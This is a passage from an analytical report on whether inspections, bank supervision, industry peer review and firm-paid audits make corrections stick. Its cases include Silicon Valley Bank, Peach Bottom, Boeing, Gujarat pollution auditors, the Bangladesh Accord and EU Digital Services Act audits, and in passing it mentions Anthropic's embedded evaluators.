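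A missing guard is easier to see than missing training, which could explain part of this result. But Chinese power plants that had invested in scrubbers still relapsed, because a scrubber cleans the air only if somebody pays to run it. Among the state-owned plants that answered to provincial or national government, those with scrubbers relapsed faster after the inspections than those without. Equipment probably makes a correction last only if it works without further effort or expense, or is hard to switch off.

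Repeat measurement has better support. Taxpayers kept paying more where a third party reported their income every year, and relapsed sooner where nobody did. But this compares different kinds of income, and people whose income no third party reports may differ in other ways. China's experience also suggests that measuring is not enough unless firms believe somebody will act on the numbers. The central government had automatic access to the pollution readings and could have watched the plants relapse, but they relapsed anyway.

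In 2015 the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision began a four-year study of its own inspections of sepsis care, where delays in treating a severe infection can kill. The study measures care repeatedly. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments* uses patient records from 24 hospitals to establish how promptly staff diagnosed and treated sepsis at the outset. Later records from the same departments can show whether care improved and whether the improvement lasted, without relying on what managers report. The baseline alone can't show whether inspection helped.

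An unannounced return should stop a firm from preparing for a known date. Devkaran and O'Farrell recommend unannounced surveys for this reason, along with more frequent reviews, though they describe such surveys as relatively untested. The Joint Commission's visits give some grounds for doubting that the possibility of a visit keeps standards up between surveys. American hospitals did not know when the surveyors would come, yet patients were safer in the week of a survey than in the weeks around it. The surprise is also only partial, because a hospital surveyed last month knows that it probably has more than a year before the next visit.

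During the first round of inspections in China, firms could not tell whether the inspectors would return, because the government announced repeat inspections only after the round ended in December 2017. Karplus and Wu suggest that firms may have treated the visit as a one-off and that regular visits might change their response. None of these studies compared firms that expected an unannounced return visit with otherwise similar firms that expected none.

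The case for making a named person responsible is the weakest. A correction may plausibly last longer if one manager has to answer for it, but none of these studies tested the idea. The Abu Dhabi hospital kept the same quality manager throughout, and its scores dipped after the survey but stayed well above their starting point, which could be cited for or against the idea.

The Chinese results offer a little indirect support. Plants that answered to the city government, which remained after the central inspectors left, relapsed more slowly than plants that answered to higher levels of government. Karplus and Wu think the city-supervised plants were less sure of escaping punishment. If so, the relapse was slowed by an authority that stayed nearby and could still act, and naming someone in a remediation plan does not by itself provide that. Even these plants returned to their old pollution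 levels within several months.

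## Supervisors who advise first: banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers

The Chinese power plants that relapsed most slowly were those whose regulator stayed close by and could still punish them. American banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers have long worked under similar arrangements. Their inspectors mostly give advice and agree corrections with them, but an authority can stop the firm from operating if necessary. In each industry, at least one firm still left serious problems uncorrected for years.

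### How an examiner's finding reaches a bank's board

Examiners are in almost constant contact with large American banks, which is why Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank supervision. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a dedicated team that meets a large bank's managers regularly, reads the reports those managers use and examines particular subjects in depth.

When the team finds a weakness that the bank has to correct, it issues a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. The OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises national banks, describes these as concerns that the board needs to see and the bank must act on.

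Supervisors can take increasingly severe steps against a bank that does not correct the problems they find. They can lower its ratings, and a large bank with a poor enough rating no longer counts as "well managed", which can prevent it from expanding or buying other firms. They can also draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that lists what the bank has to fix. More severely, the agencies can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or end its deposit insurance. This sequence closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

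The OCC points out that agencies issued such findings long before Congress gave them full enforcement authority, and quotes 1951 instructions to examiners on the importance of that part of their report.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that mainly served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. The failure cost the fund that insures American bank deposits an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's summary republished by beSpacific, a legal research blog. Michael Barr, then in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, led a review of the failure (2023). He blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also said supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

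From 2017 to 2021, supervisors rated the bank satisfactory overall and rated its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) strong. In February 2021 its parent company passed $100 billion in assets and moved into a more demanding supervisory programme with a new team. That November the team issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent. The subjects included the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency and its tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals.

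The team also considered rating the firm's governance as deficient that autumn. The team and other Federal Reserve staff decided that they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the firm satisfactory only a few months earlier. In May 2022 the new team issued another three urgent findings, on the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit. The downgrade came on 17 August 2022.

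Under the rules at the time, supervisors were expected to respond to a rating that low with at least informal enforcement action, so they began drafting a memorandum of understanding. On 1 December the team warned senior colleagues that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of their total balances. It also warned that higher interest rates had reduced the value of the securities the bank might have to sell to repay clients. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the downgrade.

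The Federal Reserve's list of findings open on the day of the failure gives the date of each. The table groups them by age and leaves out four findings on consumer protection.

| Time open by 10 March 2023 | Urgent findings | Other findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two years | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| One to two years | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Less than one year | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| All | 12 | 19 | 31 |

Five findings that called for immediate attention had therefore been open for more than a year. A finding can stay open while the bank works on it, since some corrections, such as a new computer system, take a long time. The bank also closed findings throughout the period. Supervisors had issued 54 since 2019, which implies that it had closed about 23.

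### Why supervisors were slow to escalate

Supervisors told the review that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising one. No formal policy required this, but the pressure delayed some actions and stopped others. In 2021, for example, supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they believed policymakers would not pursue it.

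The later memorandum was slow to draft for more ordinary reasons. The Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch, two parts of its head office in Washington and California's bank regulator all had to work on it, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them something to add.

Staffing had not kept up either. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. The hours supervisors spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell from 2017 to 2019, while the bank was growing fast, and the pandemic then led them to cancel examinations.

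Nobody above the supervisors corrected this. Head-office staff graded the San Francisco branch's supervision every year and always rated it at least "effective". In 2022 they rated its work on large banks "strong". The same staff also took part in decisions about the banks, and the review warns that this may lead local supervisors to defer to them.

Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) draws a different lesson from the failure, arguing that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners needed to focus on core financial risks more than they needed to be tougher.

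The list of open findings gives this argument some support. Fifteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or suppliers, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates. Supervisors were plainly late to raise interest-rate risk, the danger that mattered most. They issued that finding in November 2022, less than four months before losses on the bank's securities helped cause its failure. The count gives little evidence of how hard supervisors pressed each finding.

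However, better-aimed advice would not have been enough. The six liquidity findings were about the right subject, but all were still open 16 months later. When the Federal Reserve (2023) published the review, it accepted that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about the ones they identified.

### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Nobody holds an inquiry into a bank that supervisors kept out of trouble, so reviews of failures give a gloomy picture of supervision. Studies of many banks are better evidence of its usual effect, but they have to account for supervisors spending more time on risky banks.

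*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how supervisors spend their time and found that the largest banks in each supervisory district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. Suppose two similar banks each have $30 billion in assets, but one is the largest in its district and the other is smaller than several others in its district. Examiners will spend more time on the first, for a reason that has little to do with how it is run.

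These top-ranked banks made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns than similar banks elsewhere. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers and a colleague, adds that the benefits emerge during downturns. A study of calm years alone could therefore wrongly suggest that supervision achieves little.

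In a 2021 paper, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happens when supervision weakens. In the 1980s, the regulator of American savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders that take deposits) moved one of its district offices to another city and lost many of its examiners. Lenders in that district then took more risk than lenders elsewhere. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, groups the paper with others that use chance differences in geography to study supervision.

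Liberty Street Economics also describes work by Delis and colleagues, who found that banks became less risky after public enforcement actions such as cease-and-desist orders. Like fined factories, these banks had serious problems to correct, so the discovery of those problems may have contributed as much to their improvement as the orders did.

These studies are good evidence that supervision makes banks safer, but not that advice alone does, because a bank that has more contact with its examiners also has more contact with people who can lower its rating or start formal action.

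### New limits on what examiners can require

Since 2025, the American agencies have been changing which findings a bank must correct. The Federal Reserve (2025) published new operating principles for its examiners that November. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, said the principles sharpen supervisors' focus on material financial risks without narrowing it.

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an internal memo from April, details the changes. Examiners should issue a finding about a bank's safety as a matter requiring attention only if the problem has done significant financial harm or has a significant probability of doing so. They can raise lesser problems as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. If a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable correction, examiners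 should normally treat the problem as an observation too.

Under the memo's new approach to closing findings, examiners should generally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless those auditors are ineffective or have not checked. Examiners should then close the finding promptly, without testing whether the fix lasts. If the fix fails, they can issue a new finding or take stronger action. The Federal Reserve added guidance in its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* of 24 September 2026.

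The OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, have adopted similar limits in a rule that takes effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners can still require a bank to correct a practice before it causes harm, but only if they could reasonably expect material financial harm or if the bank has broken a banking law. They cannot turn an observation into a mandatory finding merely because the bank has repeatedly declined to act on it.

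The agencies mainly argue that examiners and directors have limited time, and that minor complaints about paperwork distract them from serious dangers. Findings that stay open after the bank has fixed the problem add to the distraction. The OCC expects the rule to save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million a year. It also argues that examiners could have acted on Silicon Valley Bank under the new standard, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. The Federal Reserve's memo requires examiners to describe each problem in plain language and say what a corrected state would look like, which should help any bank that wants to comply.

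Barr, who remained a member of the Federal Reserve's board, made the opposing case in a November 2025 speech, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025). He argued that poor management usually shows up as confused responsibilities and weak controls before it causes a shortage of capital or cash, and that a test of financial harm is likely to miss these early signs. He also objected to a plan to cut the staff of the Federal Reserve's supervision division by 30% by the end of 2026.

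Barr's objection to internal auditors rests partly on experience. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large American mortgage companies, sometimes accepted their internal auditors' word that the companies had fixed a problem the regulator had found. In 2018 the regulator's inspector general criticised it for doing so without first establishing that the auditors' work was good enough.

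Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the risk. Examiners criticised its audit oversight of liquidity in November 2021, but the Federal Reserve's list has no finding on internal audit as a whole before May 2022. Until then, an examiner following the April 2026 memo might well have accepted the auditors' judgement that the bank had fixed a problem in another area, such as its computer systems. The memo makes an exception for ineffective auditors, but this protects a bank's customers only once someone has found the problem with the auditors.

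The instruction not to test whether corrections last is the hardest to defend. Examiners could close a finding promptly, as the agencies want, and still return a year later to see whether the correction had held. Without that check, they may learn of a relapse only by chance or after it has caused damage. They would then record it as a new finding, and the closure rate would make the bank's performance look better than it is.

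The OCC concedes that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most serious risks. Nobody has yet tested that prediction in a downturn, when the benefits of supervision seem to be largest.

These rules nearly create the comparison that the randomised trials lacked, because the same examiners will visit the same banks and record some problems that the bank must correct and others that it can ignore. Even though the mandatory findings will be more serious, a researcher might learn something from cases close to the boundary. But the OCC and the FDIC forbid examiners to track, beyond ordinary examination records, whether banks act on observations, so the data may never exist.

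### Nuclear plants and an inspector without legal power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations cannot fine a nuclear plant or order it to do anything. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any one plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared danger.

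The institute sends teams of its own staff and employees from other companies' plants to watch how a plant operates. They discuss their findings with the plant's managers, report to the company's chief executive and grade the plant's performance. The public does not see the grades, but at an annual meeting the institute has shown chief executives how each company's plants performed, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers.

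Other organizations can add a financial cost to the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses plants, can fine a company or order a plant to close. The institute therefore has no enforcement powers of its own, but it works alongside a regulator with very strong ones.

The institute repeatedly criticised the way Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but despite the embarrassment, the company's senior managers did little. In March 1987 the Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

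Philadelphia Electric then had to convince the Commission that it could run the plant safely. In January 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a severe assessment that blamed its corporate management as well as the operators. The company's president and its chief executive both left soon afterwards. The plant began to restart in 1989, with the Commission's permission.

The institute made its own contribution by directing attention from the control room to the head office. But its earlier criticism of the same company had not produced such changes. The main difference in 1988 was that the plant was earning nothing and could not reopen until the regulator was satisfied. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence that a shutdown makes managers listen to advice than that peer pressure can replace a shutdown.

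American nuclear plants also became more reliable in the years after the institute opened, and the institute may well have helped. But the Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies were gaining experience with fairly new plants, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much the institute contributed.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both advises firms and enforces rules. It can fine an aircraft maker, ground its aircraft or refuse to certify new ones. In 2015 it adopted a policy of correcting honest mistakes through discussion, training and better procedures. It reserved legal enforcement for firms and individuals who break rules deliberately or recklessly, or who will not correct a problem.

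At Boeing, a finding usually went to people far below the board. The FAA also authorised some Boeing employees to do inspections and approvals on its behalf, so employees first raised many problems with colleagues. Shareholders later alleged that before two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. A Delaware judge allowed their claim to proceed in 2021, and the directors settled it without a trial.

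In late 2015 Boeing settled a series of enforcement cases with the FAA. It paid $12 million, promised to improve how it complied with the rules and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it did not. In 2021 the FAA concluded that Boeing had missed some of its targets and collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalty. By then, two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people and the FAA had grounded the plane for 20 months.

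On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection, put more inspectors in the factories and limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month. After an audit found further failures to follow manufacturing requirements, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for correcting them.

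The cap could cost Boeing much more than the earlier fines did. Suppose each aircraft sells for $50 million and Boeing could otherwise build 42 a month.

Sales delayed by the cap = (42 − 38) × 12 × $50 million = $2.4 billion a year

That is more than 400 times the deferred penalty that the FAA collected in 2021. The cap also gave Boeing a reason to fix its factories, because it could build more only after the FAA was satisfied with them. In October 2025, after further reviews of the production lines, the FAA let Boeing raise output to 42 a month.

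It is less clear how much of any improvement came from the cap. For much of 2024, Boeing's own quality problems and then a strike kept output below 38 a month, so the cap did not always limit production. Boeing also replaced its chief executive that year and faced angry airlines, investors and prosecutors. The FAA's decision to relax the cap shows that the agency was satisfied, but not that the improvements will last.

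### When advice carried weight

In these cases, advice had the most visible effect when someone could impose serious consequences and the firm had reason to believe they would. Philadelphia Electric changed its leadership after a regulator closed its plant. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could expand production. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had ample legal authority, but they had dropped one enforcement action and were still drafting another when the bank failed.

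We can therefore infer little from a legal power until we know how readily its holder uses it. The nuclear institute had no powers, yet its criticism was very influential while the Commission was keeping Peach Bottom closed. Dozens of the Federal Reserve's findings stayed open despite its many powers. The size of the penalty also matters. The FAA fined Boeing before 2024, but the fines were tiny compared with the company's sales.

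Fear of penalties may not explain every case. Silicon Valley Bank grew faster than its controls, and its managers may have wanted to correct the findings but lacked the staff or the skill. If so, an earlier order might have helped mainly by stopping the bank's growth until its controls caught up. The public records do not show what the managers expected their supervisors to do, so they cannot be used to test whether fear of penalties mattered.

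These histories also come from firms that failed badly enough to prompt an investigation. Most banks that correct a finding after a private conversation never appear in a public report, partly because American bank examinations are confidential. If advice works well in 95 cases out of 100, a collection of disasters will contain only the other five. Investigators already know that the firm failed, which makes a finding that seemed routine at the time look like an obvious warning.

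Nobody can rerun the events with one thing changed, either. A tougher Federal Reserve might have saved Silicon Valley Bank, or announcing a formal order might have frightened depositors into leaving sooner. The nuclear institute might eventually have persuaded Philadelphia Electric without the shutdown, although several years of criticism had not done so.

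## Audits chosen and paid for by the audited firm

A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can usually hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the findings, whereas a bank cannot replace its examiners. An auditor who reports many faults therefore risks losing the client to one who reports fewer, which raises doubts about whether the report is accurate. Even if it is, the firm may not act on it.

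### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such audits are truthful comes from Gujarat, where a 1996 court ruling requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor measures pollution on three visits and sends the results to the plant and the state pollution regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

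Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, in a trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.

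In the second year, an auditor's fee also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the engineers also visited plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the trial's estimates for all pollutants together.

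| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The usual system was especially inaccurate for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the engineers found only 19% there.

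Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. This suggests the false reports came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest auditors.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting clients despite the back-checks, and without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

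### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimated fall in average pollution also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

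The dirtiest plants probably responded most because, as in the Gujarat inspection trial, the regulator reserved its harshest measures for them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

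These auditors had no enforcement powers, but they reported to a regulator that did and used them. In the year before the trial, it had utilities disconnected at about one plant in ten. The trial is good evidence that honest reports can change firms when there is a regulator willing to act on them, but not that they would without one. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

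### Checking the auditors

Similar conflicts of interest seem to affect audits of the factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

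Without back-checks, a low violation count could mean either a good factory or a poor audit. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find that the factory has fixed its earlier problems. But it is hard to see why less trained auditors would consistently be sent to better factories, so their lower counts suggest that they missed violations.

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress tried to control it by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board inspects those auditors and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. If the board criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for a year and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by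 then, which gives the firm a reason to fix it in time.

Some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so researchers could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Nemit Shroff, 2020) found that foreign companies raised more outside capital and invested more after the board inspected their auditors.

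Shroff's result is about the credibility of company accounts, which is only indirect evidence that the audits were better. Countries that kept the inspectors out may also differ in other ways that affect auditing. Still, both studies suggest that public inspection can improve audits even when the client pays the auditor. But the board's inspections, like the Gujarat reform, come with consequences for the auditor.

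### Nike's suppliers

An accurate audit may still leave a factory unchanged. In 2007, the political scientist Richard Locke and his colleagues published a study of Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. They found that conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or become worse over time.

Nike, the buyer, ran this programme, so we can't blame the result simply on suppliers choosing lenient auditors. Nike had other reasons to be lenient, since it also wanted cheap shoes and clothes delivered on time. A factory that receives a large order late may have to break Nike's limit on working hours or miss the deadline.

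Locke's team also compared two Mexican clothing factories with similar audit scores. Workers at one earned more, did less forced overtime and had more say in how they worked. Nike's staff had worked more closely with that factory's managers on how to organise production. Locke concluded that audits achieved more when buyers combined them with this kind of help. Two factories are too few to establish that, but the comparison shows that an audit score can miss differences that matter a great deal to workers.

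Sarosh Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021), which uses much more recent data, is similarly discouraging. It finds little sustained improvement in suppliers' compliance and estimates that almost half of the audits in one large auditing company's records relied on false or unreliable information, such as altered timesheets. If so, some of the improvement that companies report may not be real.

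A false assurance can be worse than none, because a buyer who sees a certificate has less reason to ask about hazards such as poor fire exits. In 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, a few weeks after the factory received a certificate for good working conditions.

Some suppliers do improve. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to be associated with better labour standards. It is therefore useful for a buyer to know which of these conditions its programme meets.

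### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited factories inside it but had mainly checked labour conditions, not whether the building was sound. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories.

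Brands in the Accord paid for the inspections, but they ran the programme jointly with the unions. Factories could not choose their own inspectors, and engineers published their findings for each factory. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand in the Accord, and the brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs.

The Accord was also legally binding on the brands, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. They brought two cases, and in January 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers.

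By 2020 the Accord counted more than 90% of the hazards found in its first inspections as corrected, although most factories had missed their original deadlines. Its engineers went back to check the repairs, which makes this figure more credible than one based on factories' own reports.

A rival programme that did not give unions the same legal rights reported much the same rate, so legal force may not have made the difference. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, run by North American retailers including Walmart and Gap, said when it closed at the end of 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Either programme's rate would be inflated if the programme stopped counting factories that lost their orders for refusing to make repairs.

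The Alliance was voluntary mainly for the retailers. It also cut off factories that failed to make repairs, and some factories belonged to both programmes. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how factories behave when they can safely ignore an inspector. It does suggest that losing customers can replace a fine, at least for factories that depend on exports. The Accord's legal force may have mattered more for holding the brands to their commitments, including paying for repairs, than for persuading factories to make them.

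Both programmes also had an easier task than Nike's auditors in one respect, because a fire door or a strengthened column is easier to check than working hours, which can change with every order.

### The case for private audits

Defenders of private audits can fairly ask what would replace them. Many producing countries have too few government inspectors, and a European brand cannot order their governments to hire more. Private auditors can work across borders and bring specialist skills, and firms pay for them instead of taxpayers.

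Auditors also have some reason to protect their reputations, because a buyer choosing a supplier has little use for a report from an auditor known to approve everyone. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They add that a few large audit firms should have more reputation to lose than many small ones, but that recent American experience shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

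The strongest point in the defenders' favour is that reform can work without replacing private auditors. The same audit firms that filed false reports under Gujarat's usual system reported much more honestly under the new one. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

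This is an argument for well-designed private audits, not for the usual kind, in which the audited firm hires its auditor directly. When Duflo and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no market with any other arrangement.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Audits of digital firms have the same problems, and it is often harder to define what the auditor should measure. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Under the settlement, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the assessor and chose it, subject to the FTC's approval.

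The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned only in 2018 that the data came from as many as 87 million people.

The privacy lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that these assessments could rely heavily on what the company's managers told the assessor. An assessor can confirm that a company follows its stated procedures without discovering that the procedures fail to protect anyone.

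In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for assessing its privacy programme. The new assessor had to do its own testing rather than rely mainly on managers' assurances, and the FTC gained the power to remove it. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. The new rules may have produced a more honest report, but any assessor would probably have looked harder after the fine and years of bad publicity.

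### New York's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff must commission an independent bias audit each year and publish the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool, and the city can fine those that break the rules, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

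The first problem is that few audits have appeared. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool it covers. Outsiders can rarely tell, since each employer decides whether its own software is covered by the law.

The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. He called it "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).

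The law also sets no level of bias at which an employer must stop using the tool. An employer that publishes a bad result can keep using the software, but it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, it risks a first fine of at most $500 and higher fines for repeated violations, but the city agency seems unlikely to notice. Some employers may therefore take less risk by skipping the audit than by getting an honest one.

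### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor grades its compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Google (2025). If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The firm then publishes a response and must give its reasons if it rejects a recommendation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine the firm up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

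The auditors appear to have been tough on their clients. In 2024 they gave negative reports to 18 of 19 services (Compact's *From regulation to reality*). In the second round, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions, one received a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. The other two had not published their reports (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

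These totals are weak evidence of whether platforms improved. In the first round, a report with any negative conclusion counted as negative overall, so a platform could correct most of its faults and still receive the same result the next year. The second round also included four new services.

The auditors were much more lenient on the most important duties, assessing and reducing serious risks to the public. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reviewed the first 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and documents. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative conclusion on these duties. The law gives little detail about how to meet them, so platforms can set much of their own standard.

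Auditors also withheld their opinions on risk management at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group that includes most of the auditors had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. So the public got no independent opinion on risk management at some of the platforms that worried the regulator most. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

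### When a platform dislikes the audit

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice. It criticised X for failing to examine how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data contributed to risks. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but did not produce the assessment. It then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and hired another auditor, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

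X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some audit rules require companies to rotate them. But X had rejected the old auditor's main criticisms, and it could have predicted that BDO, a member of the industry group, would withhold its opinion. Of the 19 platforms in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, so most platforms did not respond to bad results by switching.

Pornhub kept an auditor that had criticized it but still did not make the changes the auditor wanted. In the third round of audits, which began to appear in late 2026, FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI rejected the argument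 but had no power to do more.

More encouragingly, Scott and Jahangir also report that most companies now compare their child protection measures with detailed guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. A specific standard gives auditors a firmer basis for testing than a general duty to reduce risk. But Scott and Jahangir note that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

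### What the audits miss

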